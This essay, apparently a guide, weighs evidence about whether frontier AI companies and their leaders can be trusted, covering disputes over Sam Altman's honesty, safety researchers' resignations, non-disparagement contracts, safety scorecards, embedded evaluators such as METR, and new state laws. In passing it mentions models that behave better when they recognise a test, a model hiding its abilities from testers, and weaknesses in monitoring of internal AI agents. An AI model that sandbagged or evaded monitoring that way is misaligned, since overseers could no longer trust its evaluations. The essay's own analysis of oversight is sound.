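No one disputes that in February, Altman publicly supported the limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models while he was privately negotiating to supply OpenAI's models to the Pentagon. He said OpenAI's agreement protected the same principles, so he may not have contradicted himself. But people who heard only his public statement would have missed the important fact that he was negotiating with the Pentagon.

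Some years earlier, OpenAI's leaders discussed a plan to make governments, including China's and Russia's, compete for its future technology. Some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI told the reporters that the plan was one of many ideas it considered, and it never went ahead. Executives often discuss and drop bad ideas, though few are as dangerous as this one.

The dispute that matters most for safety concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, about what an OpenAI lawyer thought of sending the model to the company's Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had heard this from Murati and had never asked the lawyer. He also admitted that he didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed the model and hadn't really known whether Altman was for or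 against a review.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati as well. The memo also included a third-hand claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after talking to another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said publicly that it only asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Sutskever said under oath that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. His memo and Murati's testimony should therefore count as largely one source on the incidents she reported to him.

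Murati's own testimony is stronger because she described what had happened to her. In a recording that jurors heard in May, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said that Altman told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive because she feared the company would collapse. Someone simply trying to ruin Altman would probably have left that out.

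Opinions about Altman's character are easy to quote but hard to use as evidence. Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel comfortable about Altman leading them to human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research before he co-founded Anthropic, concluded that the problem with the company was "Sam himself". Both knew Altman well, so their opinions deserve some weight. But they based those opinions on incidents, so counting the opinions as well as the incidents means counting the same evidence twice.

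### Altman's replies and the witnesses' interests

Altman testified that he is "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He attributed part of the conflict with the board to misunderstandings and said he had not been trying to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He talked to Farrow about being a people-pleaser who avoids conflict, and said he had changed over time. Farrow came away thinking that Altman is not a villain and often believes what he says when he says it.

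Misunderstandings could explain some of the incidents, but probably not why so many people had the same complaint over several years. An aversion to conflict explains more, and is a kinder and perhaps truer explanation than calculated deceit. But it doesn't help someone who has to rely on Altman's word. If he promises the same computers to both the safety researchers and the product team, one group will go without, whatever his motive.

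Many of the witnesses now have reasons to harm OpenAI. Amodei runs Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that OpenAI's board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was launched without any communication with it. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Helen Toner does not work for a competitor, but she lost her seat on the board when Altman returned. A month before his dismissal, *Decoding Intentions*, the paper on costly signals that she co-wrote, had compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. On the weekend of the dismissal, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, as Sutskever confirmed in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

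Much of this objection fails because Sutskever and Amodei gathered their evidence before they had rival companies to protect. Sutskever wrote his memos while he was still at OpenAI, and Amodei had also collected evidence there before leaving to start a competitor, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) noted. Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, so damage to the company could cost him a great deal.

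Office politics is a better alternative explanation. One of Sutskever's complaints was that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had a personal interest in that question, which may have made him readier to believe other stories against Altman.

Farrow and Marantz also spent months looking into rumours about Altman's private life that many people in the industry treated as common knowledge. Close to a dozen officials, investors and rivals called Farrow to pass such rumours on. The reporters found no evidence for the most serious one, which they learned Altman's rivals were actively spreading. Wide agreement that Altman is dishonest therefore isn't enough by itself. It is more convincing when people describe separate incidents they saw themselves.

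The jury's verdict for OpenAI in May doesn't settle anything about Altman's honesty. Jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and they never considered his main allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

There is strong evidence that many of Altman's closest colleagues could not rely on what he told them, but much weaker evidence that he dodged a particular safety test. The record might justify a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that he is unreliable when nobody can check his word, which would move an outsider from even odds to 80%. The ratio should be much closer to 1 on whether he would delay a dangerous model, because few of the incidents concern such decisions. A legislator or safety researcher dealing with Altman should ask for written commitments, preferably ones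 that an inspector can verify.

### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, whose September accusations came up earlier, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

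Coxon does well on the question of self-interest. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his stock options vested. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, so he probably gave up a lot of money. He does worse on specificity, because the charges that attracted attention don't identify a test that a company skipped or a launch that it should have stopped. He could say from experience what his colleagues believed and how hard they were racing, but whether a company is "acting responsibly" is a judgement.

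Neither company responded immediately when journalists asked about Coxon's posts. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his plan for slowing down. paddo (2026) concludes in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men never really disagreed about the facts. That seems right, and it limits what Coxon's testimony can show about Amodei. Both think AI could be catastrophic and that companies are racing, but Amodei thinks a careful company should stay in the race and Coxon doesn't. An employee's inside knowledge can't settle that argument.

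David Robinson was better placed to judge OpenAI's routine safety work. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, as 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for the Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI's method is to release a model, look for problems and improve its safeguards. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted safeguards closer to those of a nuclear plant.

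OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could also point out that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns shortly before Robinson's essay. That shows OpenAI can interrupt a sprint, but Robinson was complaining about what happens on most launches. An outside inspector could check the complaint by comparing how much time safety teams had for each of the 12 models with how much they asked for, and by counting how often OpenAI moved a launch date because of what they found.

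Robinson has a personal interest in arguing that the main problem is culture and not missing rules, because he helped write the rules. He may still be right, since a rule that requires a test doesn't guarantee that the people running it have enough time. It is less clear what he gave up, because he hasn't published his holdings, but after three and a half years he had probably earned most of his initial shares. One commenter quoted by 爱范儿 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company over conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would help readers, but a rich critic isn't necessarily insincere, since money can also free people to say what they already believed.

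Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity, but Robinson's essay is more useful for judging how a company works. An outsider who reads only one should choose the essay, a detailed complaint from the person who ran the process, over Coxon's viral post.

### Evan Hubinger and dissent from inside

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon without resigning. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

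Hubinger's statement that Anthropic lacks a plan is better testimony than his 10% estimate of the probability of extinction, though the estimate attracted more attention. Nobody inside Anthropic can observe that probability, so his figure is an informed guess that an outside researcher could also make. But he knows first-hand whether the company has a plan, because producing one is close to his job. His statement also went against the company's interest, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

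Hubinger probably took a smaller risk than a Meta employee would have by writing the same thing. Amodei already puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, so he was agreeing with his chief executive about the danger. Anthropic's tolerance would face a harder test if Hubinger publicly named a launch that he thought the company should have delayed. By staying, he can keep working on the problem and see evidence that Coxon no longer can, but he also has a reason to avoid criticizing the company in ways that would lose him his influence.

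Coxon and Hubinger hold similar views of the danger, but only one of them left. Outsiders should therefore be careful about reading a resignation as proof of alarm, or a decision to stay as approval. The choice often reflects where a person thinks they can do more good.

### Non-disparagement agreements

Some former employees stay silent because they signed a non-disparagement agreement when they left, in which they promised not to criticise the company, usually in return for money. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, it can forbid even true criticism based on public facts.

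OpenAI's exit agreement was unusually harsh. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, though he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, he hadn't known about the threat to take back shares, and OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then dropped the terms, released most former staff from them and let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

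Vox later published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). The terms and the signature are facts, but what Altman knew is still in dispute, because chief executives do sign long documents they haven't read. Even if his account is true, he didn't notice that he was signing away his employees' right to keep their savings, which is a serious failure of oversight.

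Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. After outsiders raised the issue in mid-2024, the company said it was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

Meta has gone further and enforced a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta called the book false and took her to arbitration over the agreement she had signed when she left in 2017. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks, without deciding whether her claims were true. She could owe $50,000 for each breach. Her case had little to do with AI, but it could deter people who leave Meta's AI teams with similar agreements from criticizing the company.

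These contracts greatly reduce what an outsider can learn from silence. If five senior safety researchers leave a company and are free to speak, each might have a 50% chance of criticising it if the leaders are reckless and a 10% chance if they are careful. The chance that all five stay quiet is then 3% under reckless leaders and 59% under careful ones. An outsider who began at even odds and saw all five stay quiet would now put the chance that the leaders are careful at 95%. If agreements cut each person's chance of speaking to 5% under reckless leaders and 1% under careful ones, the chance that all five stay quiet rises to 77% and 95% respectively, and the outsider would put the chance that the leaders are careful at only 55%.

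Staff may also keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October and said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Companies do have to protect secrets, especially model weights. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, objected that the public couldn't judge such a serious step without knowing what kind of information was involved. Until OpenAI explains, its remaining researchers may reasonably wonder what they can safely discuss.

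Since January, California's SB 53 has protected frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share what it receives with their directors at least every quarter, which gives the board some evidence unfiltered by the chief executive.

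The law doesn't protect a post on X or an essay in a magazine, and it probably doesn't cover a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, whose job wasn't to manage these risks. Much of the most valuable testimony may therefore reach officials but not the public. Someone with a job offer can ask to read the company's standard exit agreement before accepting. A journalist interviewing a former employee should begin by asking whether they are free to criticise the company, although under OpenAI's old terms a former employee could not have answered honestly.

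## Use published scorecards and outside inspections

Few outsiders have time to check every promise, sacrifice and resignation at even one company. Scorecards save them some of this work by rating several companies against the same list of safety practices. Inspectors can learn more, because they see things the public doesn't. But the companies still control most of the information that both scorecards and inspections rely on.

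### Three scorecards

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, on matters such as outside testing, guarding model weights and labelling AI-generated images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question asked. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

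Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, then settled the rest with their co-authors. They attribute much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording.

A low score may only mean that a company kept quiet. Eleven companies scored zero on guarding model weights, and the average was 17%. But only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two thirds.)

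A company can also get a high score with little effort. Eight companies made no models that generate sound or images but still got full marks on four questions about labelling such output, which added 13 percentage points to each company's total. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

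Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rated what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies risks, how much risk it accepts, what it does to reduce risk and who is responsible. Commitments worded "we may consider" earned fewer marks than those worded "we will". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the Canadian company Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%.

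These marks are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% by copying the best provision any of the 12 had written on each point. Most companies could therefore improve a lot without inventing anything.

The criteria test whether a framework describes a process, and a bad process can still earn marks. For example, a company gets credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. A company can also ignore what it wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Two scores need particular care. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for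 its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February with one that weakened its pledge to pause.

Stelling and colleagues also found that six signatories had not published the framework they promised in Seoul: Mistral, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. To check whether a company has since published a framework, readers can start with the list that METR links from its *Updates* page.

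The institute's own AI Safety Index is the broadest. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators and six domains. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well. The institute averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the domains, counting an A as 4 and a C as 2. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with Mistral last at 0.33.

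### Why the scores disagree

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall index grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |
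| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 (F) |

Microsoft's White House score of 73% and framework score of 18% are consistent because they measure different things. The White House score measures disclosure, and Microsoft publishes a lot about what it does. The framework score measures how firm and precise a company's commitments are in one document, and Microsoft commits to little in its framework. The index measures expert opinion of a company's whole record.

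This also explains why Meta can score slightly ahead of Google on frameworks but well behind it in the index. Meta's framework sets out specific disaster scenarios, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index reviewers also considered each company's testing, research and treatment of whistleblowers. The White House scores stop at the end of 2024 and the index stops on June 3, 2026, so neither covers this year's paused training runs and cancelled launch.

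Which score to use depends on the question. A lawyer who wants to know what a company could be held to should look at the framework scores, while a journalist who wants to know how openly it reports on itself should start with the White House scores. None of the three scores shows directly what a chief executive would do if safety became expensive.

Anthropic's first place in both the framework study and the index should also count for less than two separate findings would, because the two scorecards share evidence. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading.

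### How the index arrives at its grades

The institute let each reviewer decide how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. This is sensible because an expert can treat a serious failure as more important than a missing document. But two reviewers can give different grades for the same evidence, and outsiders can't see how often this happened because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Reading much into small differences would therefore be a mistake. For example, OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in this edition, missing a C+ by only 0.02.

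Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised. Answering the survey is a form of openness, and anyone can read the answers. The credit for endorsing the statement is harder to defend, because a leader could run a careful company and still think a ban is unwise.

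These credits probably have a small effect. If all ten indicators counted equally, going from the worst to the best mark on both would raise a company's overall score by about 0.13. That is far too little to explain the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but it could explain why Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not. Not answering can also lower a company's marks elsewhere, because reviewers have less evidence. This year, xAI failed to answer for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

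The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and it chose the reviewers and prepared their evidence. It says it picked people for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and none of the seven works for a company they graded. But some hold strong public views. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". They may well be right, but a reader who disagrees with them about regulation can expect to disagree with some of their grades. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so that reader can ignore the letter grades and judge the evidence on the two or three indicators that matter most to their decision.

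An average can also hide something a particular reader would consider decisive. Anthropic has the highest grade for current harms, a B-, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that this use didn't break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic may care more about that answer than the other 36 indicators.

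### When first place is a poor grade

A ranking shows only that the other companies did worse. Anthropic came first in the framework study with about a third of the available marks, and first in the index with a C+. Its weakest domain was existential safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In the index's table, Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in this domain, Google DeepMind has a D and the other six companies have an F. (The text of the index mentions a C-, but no company in the table has one.)

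Existential safety makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, although it covers the danger that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis say worries them most. If it made up half, and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Anthropic would still be first, but with a C (about 2.05), followed by OpenAI with 1.78 and Google DeepMind with 1.57, based on the published letter grades.

The ranking is useful to someone choosing between job offers from two of these companies. A legislator deciding whether companies can be left to supervise themselves needs the absolute grade, and the best of the nine companies getting only a D+ is a strong argument against self-supervision. A company could object that no company could earn an A, because nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. That is a fair defence of its researchers, but a much weaker one of leaders who are trying to build superintelligence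 anyway.

### From published documents to embedded evaluators

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Inspectors with more access can check some of these claims. There are roughly five levels:

1. Published documents, which anyone can read.
2. The product on sale, which anyone can test, though only after its release.
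3. The finished model shortly before release, which outside testers can try to misuse.
4. Confidential documents. For a 2025 review, for example, Anthropic gave METR a full draft of its risk report as well as the version with parts removed, and answered requests for further evidence.
5. The company itself, where embedded evaluators can watch training and question staff.

Until recently, outside inspectors usually tested the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing at that stage is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before its release. The risk also depends on things a model test can't show, such as whether the company's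 monitoring covers every use. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that the argument is right.

In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed regular audits of frontier developers, with four levels of assurance. At the first level, which they considered the best existing practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly judge one system. They recommended that the leading companies soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, so anyone relying on a favourable audit today still has to place some trust in the company's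 leaders.

Their proposal also addresses honest audits that become outdated and auditors who become too close to the company. A finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model. Auditors would choose their own tests, disclose their financial ties to the company and wait before taking a job there. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors, much as one supervises the accountants who audit listed American companies.

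Audits take money and time, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones fall behind while the public is still exposed to risks from the rest. This is a good reason to require audits by law, but companies as rich as Anthropic and Google have little excuse to wait for such a law.

### What Anthropic's evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has begun to carry out Amodei's September promise. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The six-person team has company hardware and desks. Its members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

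A month earlier, Anthropic had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. But it says no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

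Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that power matters. The evaluators, who studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and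 it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason is believable, because a detailed account of how it speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Because the experts are this uncertain, readers who see their verdict without the evidence have to take a lot on trust.

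Removals on this scale can be avoided. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risk from AI agents working inside them. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. For a reader short of time, this kind of statement is worth checking for before reading an inspector's findings.

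METR also examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and reported in October that it had found several new weaknesses. Altman has promised embedded evaluators too, so outsiders can now ask OpenAI who those evaluators are, what they can see and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

### Are the evaluators independent?

The harshest critic of the METR arrangement is a blogger who writes as SE Gyges. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. On closeness, Gyges can quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The law would probably bar an accountant with such ties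 to a company from auditing it.

METR's funding is more reassuring because it comes from donations. AI companies give METR access and free use of their models, but it can't accept money from employees of frontier AI companies. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, so it could offend Anthropic and still fund its work. But donors couldn't replace the access Anthropic gives it, including entry to the company's offices.

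So far this hasn't stopped METR from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few people and too little detail in its questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised the doubts mentioned earlier about whether Anthropic's July models had already reached the threshold for faster AI progress, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

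Accenture depends on Anthropic in a different way. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be a tiny part of its income. But it could be a large part of the income of Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations. Accenture would also have trouble selling Claude-based services to clients if its own evaluators called Claude unsafe.

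METR's criticisms deserve nearly full weight even if Gyges is right about its social ties, while praise from METR or Accenture deserves less. Suppose an independent inspector would report a serious problem at 70% of careless companies and, by mistake or bad luck, at 10% of careful ones. An outsider who starts at even odds and sees a clean report should put the chance that the company is careful at 75%. If the inspector instead depends on the company and keeps quiet about half of the problems, those figures fall to 35% and 5%, and a clean report raises the chance only to 59%. But a critical report is still seven times as likely about a careless company as about a careful one.

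Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. METR can't order Anthropic to delay a model, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, though doing so would hurt Anthropic because METR could tell the public. Evaluators without legal powers can still make it much harder for leaders to hide what they are doing, but stopping those leaders is a job for directors or regulators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The best evidence of influence would be a launch or training run that a company changed because of an evaluator's findings.

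### What the law will let outsiders check

Three state laws will make some of this compulsory. California's SB 53 has required a safety framework since January, and the framework must also cover models used only inside the company. When the largest developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The public doesn't see those reports, but from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary every year.

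The fines for breaking a framework may give a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in its text. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can hardly violate a statement that it "may consider" a pause. Readers can watch for this rewording in the changes that companies publish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline should make it harder for leaders to delay disclosing serious incidents.

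Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much outsiders learn from these audits will depend on how much of each one becomes public, and on who chooses and pays the auditors.

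Until 2028, American companies can largely decide how closely outsiders may inspect them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, so a legislator or journalist could ask their leaders to accept an audit on the law's terms in 2027 and publish the results. A leader who agreed would risk embarrassment a year before the law required an audit.

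## Combine the evidence into a judgement

"Are they trustworthy?" is a hard question to answer from a prospectus, a list of promises and a few resignations, because each of these bears on a different part of it. It is easier to picture one serious danger, such as a model that hides its abilities from its testers, and ask three questions:

1. Recognise: would the leaders realise in time that the danger was serious?
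2. Choose: having realised it, would they decide to stop despite the cost?
3. Hold: having decided, could they make the decision stick?

A dangerous project stops only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so an outsider can estimate the chance of a yes to each and multiply the three chances.

Most evidence bears mainly on one of three questions. How much time testers get and whether bad news reaches the top bear on whether a leader would recognise a danger. Commercial pressure, past sacrifices and the record on promises bear on whether the leader would choose to stop. Boards, founders' votes, staff and suppliers bear on whether that decision would hold. The invented chief executive of Halden recognised the danger but didn't choose to stop. OpenAI's directors made a firm choice when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but it held for less than five days.

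### A worked example

The first of two invented leaders is deeply engaged with safety but under heavy pressure from rivals and creditors. She has an 80% chance of recognising the danger, a 60% chance of then choosing to stop and a 70% chance of making the decision hold. Her chance of doing all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 34%.

The other leader is less engaged and has only a 60% chance of recognising the danger. But an enforced rule requires his company to stop when it finds a danger, so he has a 90% chance of choosing to stop and a 90% chance of making that decision hold. His chance of doing all three is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%. The public is safer with him, although she would make a much better impression in an interview.

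The table shows what would happen if one of the three chances rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

| Change | Engaged leader under pressure | Less engaged leader under a rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 49% |
| Certain to recognise the danger | 42% | 81% |
| Certain to choose to stop | 56% | 54% |
| Certain to make it hold | 48% | 54% |

The lowest of the three chances matters most. For the engaged leader, that is the chance that she chooses to stop, so a smaller computing bill would help her more than better tests. The less engaged leader mostly needs better tests, or outside testers who tell him what he has missed. If the engaged leader worked under the same rule, her overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%.

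### What these numbers cannot do

The inputs are guesses, and small errors in them add up. If each could be off by up to 0.1, the engaged leader's overall chance could be from 21% to 50%, and the other leader's from 32% to 70%. These ranges overlap, so the example can't prove that the rule matters more than the leader. It is more useful for finding the weakest point in a company's defences.

The three chances also affect one another. A leader who dreads stopping may be slow to recognise a reason to stop, and one who doubts that a stop would hold may not choose it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, illustrated the second problem in an interview quoted in the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Speaking only for himself, he said no level of capability would automatically make him pause. He would stop if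 an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he couldn't tell what it wanted, he would decide based on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh.

That is a reasonable way to decide, but it gives outsiders nothing definite to check in advance. It also means the chance that the leader chooses to stop should already reflect how they expect others to respond.

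The result also covers only one danger. A leader with a 90% chance of stopping each danger has only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row, if the chances are independent. And a high score doesn't show that stopping would make the world safer, because that depends partly on what rivals do next.

### Count each piece of evidence once

Before estimating the three chances, it helps to sort the evidence by source, because several scorecards may rely on the same one. For example, an outsider might start at even odds and see three favourable scorecards, each of which would double the odds on its own. The outsider's estimate should rise to 89% if the scorecards are independent, but only to 67% if all three rest on the same company documents.

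Real scorecards usually fall somewhere in between. If the second and third contain some new evidence, each might multiply the odds by 1.4 instead of 2, which gives 80%. To choose a number, the outsider can ask how surprising the second scorecard would be to someone who had already read the first.

Double counting can also be unfair to a company. Anthropic's decision to drop its general pause pledge appears in a ledger of promises, in news reports, in the opinions of experts who grade the company and in former employees' complaints. If the decision halves the odds, an outsider who began at 50% should end at 33%, but one who counts it four times, once for each source, will end at 6%.

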